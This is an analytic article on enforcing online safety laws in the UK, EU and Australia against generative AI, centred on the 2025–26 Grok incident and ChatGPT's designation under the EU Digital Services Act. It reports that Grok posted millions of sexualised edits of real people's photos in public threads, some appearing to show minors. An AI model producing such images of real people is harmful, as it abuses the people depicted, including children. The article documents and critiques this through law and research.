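# Enforcement of online safety laws against generative AI after incidents

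## Online safety law and the difference between rules before and after harm

An online safety law requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal or harmful content, and gives a regulator the power to penalise those that don't. Australia passed one in 2021, the European Union in 2022 and the United Kingdom in 2023. Legislators had social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind, but since 2025 regulators have used all three laws against generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request), usually after a public scandal. In January 2026, for example, the British regulator and the European Commission each opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its AI chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people.

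Incident-driven enforcement is action that a regulator starts because a particular harmful event has become known, even if the duty it enforces existed beforehand. It overlaps with ex ante rules, which are duties that a company must meet before it releases a product or before any harm occurs. Commentators often contrast the two, but much of what regulators enforce after a scandal is an ex ante rule. The requirements of the three laws explain why.

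### The three laws in outline

Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, also regulates online safety. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* applies chiefly to search engines and "user-to-user services", meaning internet services where users may encounter content that other users generated, uploaded or shared there. The UK government's April 2025 explainer, *Online Safety Act*, lists social media, file-sharing sites, forums, dating services and instant messaging as examples. Sites that publish their own pornography have a separate duty to check users' ages. The Act covers a foreign company's service if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK, or is accessible in the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there.

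The central duty is the risk assessment, a written analysis of possible harms. Section 9 of the UK Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content. The provider must separately assess each kind of "priority" illegal content, the most serious kinds, which include child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and intimate image abuse. It must also consider who its users are, how its algorithms spread material, which functions make offences easier to commit, and whether its business model raises or lowers the risk. The important provision for AI features is section 9(4), which requires a further assessment *before* a provider makes any significant change to the design or operation of its service.

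Other duties follow from the assessment. Providers must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering priority illegal content and remove it quickly once they know of it. Services that children are likely to use have similar duties covering pornography and other harmful material. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the duties to protect children in July 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

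The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers "intermediary services", companies that carry or store other people's information, and their duties increase with the type and size of service. PTAC's *The Digital Services Act*, a slide deck from the Latvian regulator, shows four tiers. The lowest is internet access providers, followed by hosting services such as cloud storage, then online platforms such as social networks and app stores. The highest is very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission is the main regulator for the top tier, and national regulators supervise the rest.

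The Act's heaviest duties apply only to the top tier, very large services. Under Article 34, these services must assess at least once a year the "systemic risks" that stem from their design or use, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They must also carry out an assessment before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, a requirement that closely resembles the British rule on significant changes. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *The Commission takes the lead* that only the European Commission can enforce these duties. A national regulator worried about a new AI feature on a very large platform therefore cannot use them.

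Australia's law is more piecemeal. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021) gives the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) powers over particular pieces of material. eSafety can order a service to remove an intimate image posted without consent, a search engine to delete a link, or an app store to stop offering an app. The Act cut the time platforms have to remove material after a notice from 48 hours to 24, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Act 2021 receives Royal Assent*.

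Besides these notices, there are rules about how services run their systems. Industry bodies draft codes, which eSafety registers. If the industry fails to produce an adequate code, eSafety can write a binding standard instead. A company that breaches a code faces a civil penalty only if it then ignores a direction to comply, whereas a company that breaches a standard can be penalised immediately. eSafety's *Regulatory information* describes a softer set of rules, the Basic Online Safety Expectations, as the government's expectations for a broad range of services. eSafety can require companies to report on how they meet them.

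| | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Online Safety Act 2023 | Digital Services Act (2022) | Online Safety Act 2021 |
| Regulator | Ofcom | European Commission for very large platforms and search engines; national regulators for the rest | eSafety Commissioner |
| Services covered | User-to-user services, search services, sites publishing their own pornography | Intermediary services, with extra duties for online platforms and most of all for very large ones | Social media, messaging, websites and apps, search engines, app stores, hosting and internet providers |
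| Main duties | Assess risks, including before significant changes; take proportionate measures against illegal content; protect children | For very large services: assess systemic risks yearly and before critical new functions; reduce those risks | Obey removal notices; comply with industry codes and standards; report on safety when eSafety requires it |
| Maximum penalty | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | A$49.5 million before the 2026 amendments |
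| Can access be blocked? | Yes, by court order in the most serious cases | Only as a last resort, with a court involved | Before 2026, internet providers blocked only violent extremes; a court could order a service to cease |

In Britain, regulations in force since 8 October 2025 define "qualifying worldwide revenue" for penalties, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). Senior managers can also face criminal action if they don't ensure the company answers Ofcom's requests for information. In the EU, the 6% ceiling on fines comes with an obligation to take corrective measures, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025).

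The Australian figure is not in the 2021 Act, which set the penalty for breaching a standard at 500 penalty units. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024), which set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, raised this to 30,000 units. Companies face five times the listed number, according to the law firm Coleman Greig's *Tightening the law around online content*. A unit was worth A$330 until 1 July 2026, so the maximum was 30,000 × 5 × A$330, or A$49.5 million. The unit then rose to A$364, according to *Penalty unit increase 1 July 2026*, a notice from CBD, a government scheme on buildings' energy use. This raised the maximum to A$54.6 million for conduct from that date.

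Many breaches carry far less. In 2026 Australia's Federal Court ordered X Corp to pay a penalty of A$650,000 in a case about a reporting notice that eSafety had issued in February 2023, as The Lawyer Mag's *Federal Court makes Elon Musk’s X pay $750k* reports. The judge considered a sum "near the maximum" appropriate, according to Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures*. Anyone who quotes the A$49.5 million as the price of defying eSafety should check which duty the company broke. (A new Australian law of November 2026 raises maximum penalties to 5% of global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).)

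Blocking is rarer than fining in all three systems. A British court can order internet providers to block a site, or payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from it, but only where that is proportionate and prevents significant harm. The law professor Steve Peers (2026) describes the EU's threshold for a ban as very high, essentially requiring a refusal to remove illegal content, with a court as a further safeguard. Australia's 2021 Act let eSafety require internet providers to block material only if it promoted, incited, instructed in or depicted "abhorrent violent conduct". The Federal Court could also order a company to stop providing a service, but only after two contraventions within twelve months and a finding that the service posed a significant community safety risk. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, Australia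 has since added blocking notices for nudification services, which use AI to turn photos of clothed people into nude or sexual images.

### Approval, advance duties and liability

Are these laws rules for before harm or for after it? The question runs together three different legal arrangements.

Under pre-release approval, a company may not release a product, such as a medicine, until an authority has cleared it or it has passed a required test. The company must show that the product is safe enough.

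An advance duty also applies before anything goes wrong, but the company itself is responsible for meeting it before launch. Similarly, a restaurant has to keep its kitchen clean from the day it opens, though an inspector may come only because customers have fallen ill.

Liability for harm already done requires somebody to pay damages or face punishment. The online safety laws include some liability of this kind. The British Act created an offence of intimate image abuse, in effect since 31 January 2024, which applies to the individual who shares the image. Under Australia's Act, a person who posts an intimate image without consent, or threatens to, can face a civil penalty. Peers notes that it is unsettled whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaching the Digital Services Act.

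For the companies that run services, though, the three statutes consist mostly of advance duties. Under section 9 of the British Act and Article 34 of the European one, a provider that has done its risk assessment may launch without waiting for a regulator's approval. The UK Parliament made risk assessments enforceable requirements in their own right, so a provider that skips one has broken the law even if no harm ever occurs on its service. Conversely, an illegal image on a platform does not by itself prove a breach, because the duty is to take proportionate measures and some material will get past them. Australian removal notices are the main exception to the pattern of advance duties, since eSafety can only order the removal of material that is already online.

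The two investigations of X show how a duty that applies before harm can look reactive when regulators enforce it after an incident. X had to have an illegal content risk assessment in place by 16 March 2025. Ofcom opened its case almost ten months later, on 12 January 2026, after the reports about Grok. It set out to examine, among other things, whether X had carried out a suitable and sufficient assessment. Two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry into, among other things, whether X had sent the Commission a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them.

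The law does not require regulators to wait for an incident before acting. On 6 November 2026 eSafety recorded an action against a service for failing to carry out risk assessments and to provide its risk profile on request. The entry in eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* mentions no harmful event, though there may have been one, since eSafety withheld the service's name on public safety grounds. Whether regulation is reactive or ex ante therefore depends largely on when enforcement starts, which a regulator can change without a new statute.

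Even if Ofcom checked every risk assessment on the day of a launch, the launch would still go ahead and Ofcom would still have to build a case. It would first issue a provisional notice of contravention, stating that it has reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the law, and then consider the company's reply before deciding. Delay under an advance duty therefore leaves the public exposed while the company carries on, whereas delay under pre-release approval costs the company money. A breach is also harder to prove before an incident, because any dispute over whether an assessment was "suitable and sufficient" is about forecasts. Afterwards, the regulator can point to what the company failed to foresee. This is probably one reason, along with political pressure, why regulators so often act after a scandal.

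### Deciding whether a rule caused a change

Companies change their products for many reasons, including bad press, advertisers' concerns, lawsuits and existing plans. After a scandal, several of these can arise within weeks of a regulator's letter, so it is easy to overstate the law's effect. A claim that a rule changed a company's conduct is well supported when the change closely followed the legal step, appeared only where the rule applied, and the company gave the rule as the reason in its own statements or documents.

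Timing is the easiest of these to check, but also the most likely to mislead. During its investigation of X, Ofcom also found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their users were adults could still reach pornography behind X's age gates. X made immediate changes when Ofcom raised this. Ofcom says the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, so public anger over Grok is a poor alternative explanation for the changes. But Ofcom does not state whether X changed its age gates only in the UK, so this case provides strong evidence on timing but none on place.

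Where a company changes its product can help show whether it was responding to a law or a scandal, because scandals cross borders more easily than laws do. According to eSafety, its enforcement action in 2025 against some of the most widely used nudification services led them to withdraw from Australia. Withdrawal from one country is stronger evidence of that country's regulator having an effect than a worldwide shutdown would be, although eSafety's account calls for some caution because it is describing its own success. A worldwide change is weaker evidence against a regulator's influence than a local change is for it, since a company may respond to one country's law by changing its product everywhere because a single version is cheaper to maintain.

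Documents can link a change directly to a rule. In August 2026 the games platform Roblox gave eSafety an undertaking to take specified actions to comply with named sections of an Australian industry standard, including one that requires private accounts by default for children under 16. The case does not involve AI, but few documents tie a company's promise to a legal provision so clearly. The undertaking does not show whether Roblox kept that promise. Public statements are less reliable evidence of why a company made a change, because it may present a forced change as its own idea or blame a regulator for a commercial decision.

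Where only one or two of the three conditions hold, the rule is one of several possible causes. The test also favors incident-driven enforcement, because it relies on a visible change after a legal step with a known date, which such enforcement produces when it works. If a company drops a risky feature at the design stage because an assessment under section 9(4) went badly, outsiders have no before and after to compare, and perhaps no public document either. A short list of proven effects is therefore weaker evidence against ex ante rules than against enforcement after an incident.

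## How the Grok image incident came to regulators' attention

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has owned X since March 2025. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) explains that people can use Grok on its own website and app, in a private tab on X, or by mentioning the public account @grok in a post. The scandal began with the public account. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the thread, where the woman and everyone else could see it.

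### From the new feature to the first letters

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website, and users increasingly asked @grok to undress people on X, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Such requests grew throughout December. On 29 December X made them easier with a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. After Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

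AI Forensics' timeline lists an "apology" on the Grok account on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reports that by 3 January the account had also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". Yaşar treats the second post as an admission by X. It may not be one, because a chatbot can generate such a post whether or not anyone at the company has noticed a problem. On 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, saying they would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded illegal content.

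Governments reacted within days. On 2 January French authorities widened an existing investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people). India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, a week after the feature's release, and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. eSafety also wrote to X to ask about its safeguards. On 8 January the European Commission extended a preservation order, requiring X to keep all its internal material on Grok until the end of 2026. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and Ofcom opened its formal case on 12 January.

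### What the researchers counted

AI Forensics published the first large study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It used two separate collections from 25 December to 1 January: 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok, and 20,000 images that the account had generated. The study found that at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. About 95% were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post.

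The widely quoted percentages come from Bouchaud's analysis of the images. Google's Gemini model described each one, and Bouchaud checked a hundred by hand. About 53% showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. In most of the cases Bouchaud describes, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and made an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men had then asked for sexualised versions in the replies.

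Later accounts changed these numbers. Computer Weekly applied the 53% to the 50,000 posts. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) reported that more than half of all AI-generated images on X showed people "with their clothes digitally removed". Bouchaud had counted what people wore in the finished images, and only in a sample of Grok's images. AI Forensics itself later described all 50,000 posts as requests for images, and changed "18 years old or younger" to "under 18".

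The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated how many sexualised images Grok made in the eleven days after the feature's launch. It used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised images of adults or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies a total of about 3 million. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in the sample, each representing about 231 on X. If CCDH drew its sample at random, the true figure is likely between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, allowing only for sampling error and not for any mistakes about a person's age.

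A separate count by the New York Times supports the larger number. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one person may appear in many images and some users, including Musk, were happy to be shown in a bikini.

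The number for children is less certain. CCDH's 101 images are 0.5% of its sample, while Bouchaud's 30 are 0.15% of a sample of the same size. Bouchaud covered earlier dates and used a narrower category, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Applying Bouchaud's lower share to all 4.6 million images would still give about 7,000 images of children.

CCDH said the 23,000 images "appear to depict children", as quoted in an Agence France-Presse story carried by LexisNexis. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* turned this into "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds". The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse material (CSAM) images, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a researcher's category as a legal finding. A sexualised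 image of a child is not always CSAM in law. That depends on the country's definition and the particular picture, and an AI model's guess at somebody's age cannot settle it. Ofcom and the European Commission were more careful, and both wrote of material that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material. Some of the images probably did meet the definition, because Bouchaud documented requests concerning teenagers that went far beyond swimwear, and Grok complied with them. Whether the images are CSAM matters less for X's duties in Britain than it would in a criminal trial, because intimate image abuse is also priority illegal content there.

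### How the news reached regulators

Before Ofcom first contacted X, regulators had mostly journalism and public anger to go on. International news agencies were carrying the story by 3 January, and Ofcom said it was responding to reports about the Grok account. AI Forensics' study came out the same day Ofcom contacted X. CCDH's figure of 3 million, the best-known number from the affair, cannot have prompted Ofcom's investigation, because CCDH published it on 22 January, ten days after Ofcom opened the case and a few days before the Commission opened its own.

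Politicians responded to the news with formal requests. In France, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, took up the matter before authorities acted on 2 January. In Brazil, the legislator Erika Hilton asked the public prosecutor and the data protection authority to investigate X and suspend Grok in the country. In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote to Ofcom to ask what it intended to do, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *Online Safety Act*. Ofcom opened its case after that letter and X's reply, so it's hard to separate the effect of political pressure from that of an unsatisfactory reply.

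Official complaints were a much weaker signal. eSafety saw reports about Grok rise "from almost none to several" over a couple of weeks. Australians are only a small share of X's users, and some victims may not have known about the pictures or about eSafety. Still, a regulator relying on its own complaints would have seen only a handful of cases while Grok was making millions of sexualised images. Some victims took their complaints elsewhere. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January after explicit deepfakes of her appeared on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

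### Whether X had to report the incident

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report suspected criminal offences to law enforcement, according to X's *Independent Audit* (FTI Consulting, 2024), which found that X had a process for identifying and reporting threats to life or safety. These reports go to the police and concern particular suspected offences, so the Commission would not learn from them that a new feature was producing illegal images on a large scale. X must also report to the Commission on a risky new function, but that report is due before launch.

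It is less clear whether British or Australian law obliged X to notify anyone. None of the main duties in either country requires a company to report an incident unprompted, though other provisions may apply. Before the story broke, eSafety had sent X notices requiring it to report on how it dealt with child sexual exploitation, including on generative AI features such as Grok. eSafety therefore already knew about the general risk, but learned the scale of the harm from the scandal.

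### What X's risk reports left out

The annual risk reports required by the EU should have covered this kind of problem in advance. X had produced three before the incident, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the dissemination of CSAM a "low risk item".

Some of this omission is excusable. X finished the first report, *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), in September 2023, two months before xAI released Grok. The third covers the year to June 2025, so it could not have assessed the editing feature, which came out that December. X also removed some passages before publication and described a separate process for assessing important new functions before launch, so an unpublished assessment of the editing feature may exist. The Commission's investigation should establish whether it does. But none of this explains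 why the second and third reports left out a chatbot already built into X. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X had to assess. Yaşar leans the same way but considers the meaning of "related system" unsettled.

The third report also shows how X arrived at its low rating. X (2025) scored each risk without safeguards, then multiplied that score by one for the strength of its safeguards. This lowered the rating for CSAM from high to low. To judge how widely CSAM spread, X looked at the share of user reports that concerned it, and it noted that no particular incident in the past year had changed the risk. This method relies on past complaints and incidents, which don't exist for a feature that hasn't been released.

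X discussed generative AI only as a source of material that people might make and then spread on its platform. Its safeguards reflected that assumption. X suspended users who posted CSAM and scanned uploads for matches with the digital fingerprints of known images. Such scanning can't detect a newly generated image until someone has identified it, and suspending the account that posted it makes little sense when the account belongs to the company.

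X was more candid in the report about adult victims. It rated gender-based violence, a category that includes non-consensual nudity, as a medium risk, partly because, it said, it had no proactive enforcement against such nudity. X had connected its systems to StopNCII, but that service blocks intimate images that victims have already identified, so it could do little for a woman whose picture Grok had just altered.

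Independent auditors are supposed to catch weaknesses in these assessments. In 2024, the auditor FTI found gaps in X's risk management, but X declined to carry out its recommendations. X then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was already investigating (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, 2025). X published the third risk report and the new audit in late November 2025, about a month before it released the editing feature. FTI's criticisms didn't concern Grok, so it is unclear whether a tougher second audit would have prevented the incident, but it would have given the auditor a chance to ask why Grok was missing from the assessments.

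### Why outsiders raised the alarm

Outsiders were the first to make the problem public, but X and xAI may have known earlier, since only they could see all the requests as they came in. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would make it plausible that nobody was watching closely. Musk, however, was paying attention to Grok. On 7 and 8 January he published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating its users and features, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Better monitoring might have made a difference if the company didn't know about the problem, but if it knew and carried on, it was unwilling to act, and a better risk assessment might not have changed much.

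The alarm also depended on the unusual choice to have @grok post its pictures in public. This let victims find them, journalists show that the story was true, and researchers collect 20,000 images without the company's help. AI Forensics also analysed about 2,000 user conversations from Grok's own website. The overwhelming majority of the material showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the pictures on X. AI Forensics passed these findings to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation whose reports of illegal content must be prioritised by platforms. Yet the bikini pictures on X caused the international scandal. Which images regulators heard about first seems to have depended more on public visibility than on severity.

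Outside researchers also can't be sure of access, even to a public network. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images on the platform, a problem that went well beyond Grok.

Ofcom made first contact a week after the release, which was quick for a regulator but slow relative to Grok's output. By CCDH's figures, Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute over eleven days, and that period had ended before X's reply to Ofcom was due on 9 January.

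## Which AI features each law covers

AI Forensics found its most explicit Grok material on the chatbot's own website, but Ofcom opened its case against X. It did so because Britain's Online Safety Act covers a social network with a chatbot inside it much more fully than a standalone chatbot. A standalone chatbot is one that people use one to one in its own app or website. EU and Australian law have different gaps, so one regulator can have the power to act on a picture when another does not.

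### The British test

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained when the Act applies to a chatbot, starting with the service as a whole. A chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. A chatbot that lets users share content with each other counts as a user-to-user service, one that searches several sites or databases counts as a search service, and one that can generate pornography falls under the rules for pornography publishers.

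Even when a chatbot is in scope, the duties cover only some of what it produces. Part 3 of the Act, which contains the duties on illegal content and children's safety, applies to content that users share with each other and content that people encounter in or through search results. Part 5 requires age checks for pornography. Neither part applies when a chatbot privately makes a non-pornographic picture for a user without searching the internet. This holds even if the same app is a regulated search service when it looks up the news.

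Ofcom had given examples of covered services more than a year before the Grok scandal, also in response to incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot, and users of another service had made chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British children who had died. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom explained that an app is a user-to-user service if several people can talk to a chatbot in a group chat, or if users can create chatbots and share them with others. Anything those user-made chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. A standalone tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites is a search service.

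Similar products can be classified differently under this test. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares two companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner. No other user encounters a Replika user's conversations with their AI partner, so Replika doesn't seem to be a user-to-user service. Girlfriend GPT does seem to be one, because users can share the characters they create. If a chatbot on each service encouraged a user to self-harm, the Part 3 duties could apply to Girlfriend GPT but not to Replika, though the danger to the user would be the same.

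Part 5 can cover a companion chatbot that Part 3 does not, but only for pornographic images, video or audio, and only to keep children from accessing them. Ofcom has used Part 5 to investigate the age checks of Novi, whose companion chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The investigation does not cover what the chatbot tells lonely or suicidal adults.

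### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not image creation in the Grok app

*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) points out that X is a user-to-user service because its users share posts with each other, and that having a chatbot doesn't change this. Ofcom could therefore ask whether X had assessed the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network and whether it took them down quickly, without having to show that making them was unlawful.

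Under Part 3 of the Act, a user-to-user service has to act only on user-generated content. Winston Taylor argues that this excludes posts from accounts the provider controls, whether a person or a chatbot writes them, so X could claim that pictures from its own @grok account were not user-generated. However, section 55 includes content that somebody generates or shares using "software or an automated tool applied by the user". This reading fits the facts better, because a man who replies to a woman's photograph with "put her in a bikini" is applying a tool, and the picture appears in the thread because he asked for it. It also makes it easier to show that the content is illegal, since that usually depends on somebody having had the state of mind that the offence requires. The man who made the request plainly can have that state of mind, whereas the Act leaves open whether a chatbot can.

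In the standalone app, the user receives the picture privately, so no other user encounters it, and it doesn't come from a search. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". That left only Part 5, under which Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate the age checks of xAI, the app's provider. Because age checks only protect children from seeing pornographic images, a company with excellent checks could let adults nudify their colleagues without breaching Part 5.

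Criminal law did not fully cover creating images either. In January 2026 it was already a crime in Britain to share an intimate image without consent, or to possess one of a child. Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent became a crime only on 6 February. In mid-January, Simmons & Simmons noted that the creation offence was neither in force nor on the Act's list of priority offences. Adding it to the list would probably not have helped Ofcom with the standalone app, because the duties on priority offences still apply only to shared or searched content. Data protection law doesn't have this limit, and the UK's Information Commissioner opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act's illegal content duties to AI services.

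### How EU law reaches Grok

The European Commission has designated X but not Grok under the Digital Services Act, so the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to Grok only through X. The Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the Act if they were integrated into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

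Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", including algorithmic systems. How much of Grok the assessment must cover depends on what counts as a related system. The recommender that picks posts for a user's feed clearly does, but this is less clear for a chatbot that another company in the same group develops.

Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is covered either as part of X's service or as a related system. Vergnolle bases this on corporate law and the technical links between X and Grok, and adds that platforms' risk reports would be of little use if platforms could choose which integrated services to leave out. The Commission's past practice gives this view some support. When it fined X €120 million in an earlier case in December 2025, it took a "functional approach" to who counts as the provider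 of a service, looking at substance over formal labels, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). On that approach, X could not exclude Grok merely because xAI builds the model.

The argument that Grok is a related system of X is very hard to dispute for the public @grok account, whose pictures are posts on X. It is also strong for the private Grok tab, which is a feature of X even though nobody else sees the conversation. It is much weaker for the standalone app, which has the same owner and name, because a picture made there reaches X only if somebody posts it. If a shared owner and model were enough, every Google product that uses Gemini would be a related system of Google Search, which seems far too broad. X must still consider the risk that people will post pictures from the Grok app, because Article 34 includes how people use its service. That would cover the spread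 of the pictures on X but probably not their creation in the app, which is close to the British result.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Until then, the category had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT "would have been different" if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

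The Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and "returns results in any format". In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classifies ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

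*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) made the case at greater length six months earlier. It argues that a prose answer is still a result, since the definition allows any format. Some websites block ChatGPT, but the definition's words "in principle" allow for that, and Google doesn't index every page either. The paper also cites a recital in the EU's AI Act (a separate law on AI systems and models) which recognises that a chatbot can be used to provide a search engine if it searches the web and works what it finds into its answer.

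The main legal objection to applying the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT is that it may not be an intermediary service. The Act has three kinds: services that only transmit information, services that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosting services that store it at a user's request. In Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata says ChatGPT doesn't seem to fit any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that it is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts. That argument seems weak, since many websites store what their users type. A better reply is that scholars also disagree about which kind Google Search is, yet the Act plainly covers search engines. OpenAI could still ask the EU courts to decide. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their own designations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated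 as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

The user numbers were less open to dispute. OpenAI has to publish its average monthly users in the EU, and the threshold for designation is 45 million. It declared 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. The designation was based on the second figure. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count, about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. These figures cover only ChatGPT's search features.

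The designation required no scandal because it depends on the number of users. About ten months passed between OpenAI's first declaration of 120.4 million users and the Commission's decision, and the extra duties begin four months after the decision. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the end of November, but four months from 31 August is the end of December. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI therefore still had only the general duties for search engines.

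The new duties will certainly cover ChatGPT's search function, but it is less clear whether they cover the rest of ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe that most people mainly use ChatGPT as a chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web, and that the decision doesn't appear to distinguish chat from search. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. Similarly, PPC Land reports that WhatsApp's designation is based on the users of its Channels feature.

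Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is arguable that the chat function is a "related system" of the search engine, the same phrase that matters for Grok. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so a user may not know which function produced an answer, which supports their view. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that 46% of queries involve a search. They argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it meets the same need for information. This stretches the definition of a search engine, which requires a search of websites.

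Image generation is even further from search, because ChatGPT can alter an uploaded photograph without looking anything up. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the Commission didn't designate this function, while the Commission could reply that search and image generation share the same assistant, account and text box. The Commission's decision on Grok may affect OpenAI too, since a broad reading of "related system" in the case against X would make it harder to keep ChatGPT's image tool out of a risk assessment.

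If the chat function does count, outside researchers may also benefit, because ChatGPT's conversations, unlike @grok's posts, are private. After designation, researchers vetted by regulators can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks.

### Australia's codes and standards

Australia's codes and standards cover generative AI directly, so Australia doesn't need to decide whether a chatbot resembles a social network or a search engine. One industry standard, for websites and apps, has separate categories for generative AI services that could produce the most harmful material and for platforms that distribute AI models. It is one of the Unlawful Material Codes and Standards, which, according to eSafety, require companies to act against child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and material showing extreme crime and violence.

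Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have added rules on legal but adult content since 9 March 2026, covering services that include AI chatbots. A companion chatbot must either not generate sexually explicit material or check its users' ages, and it must provide crisis and mental health information. These rules apply to conversations between one person and a chatbot, so a service such as Replika has duties in Australia even if it never produces an image, although it seems to fall outside Britain's Part 3.

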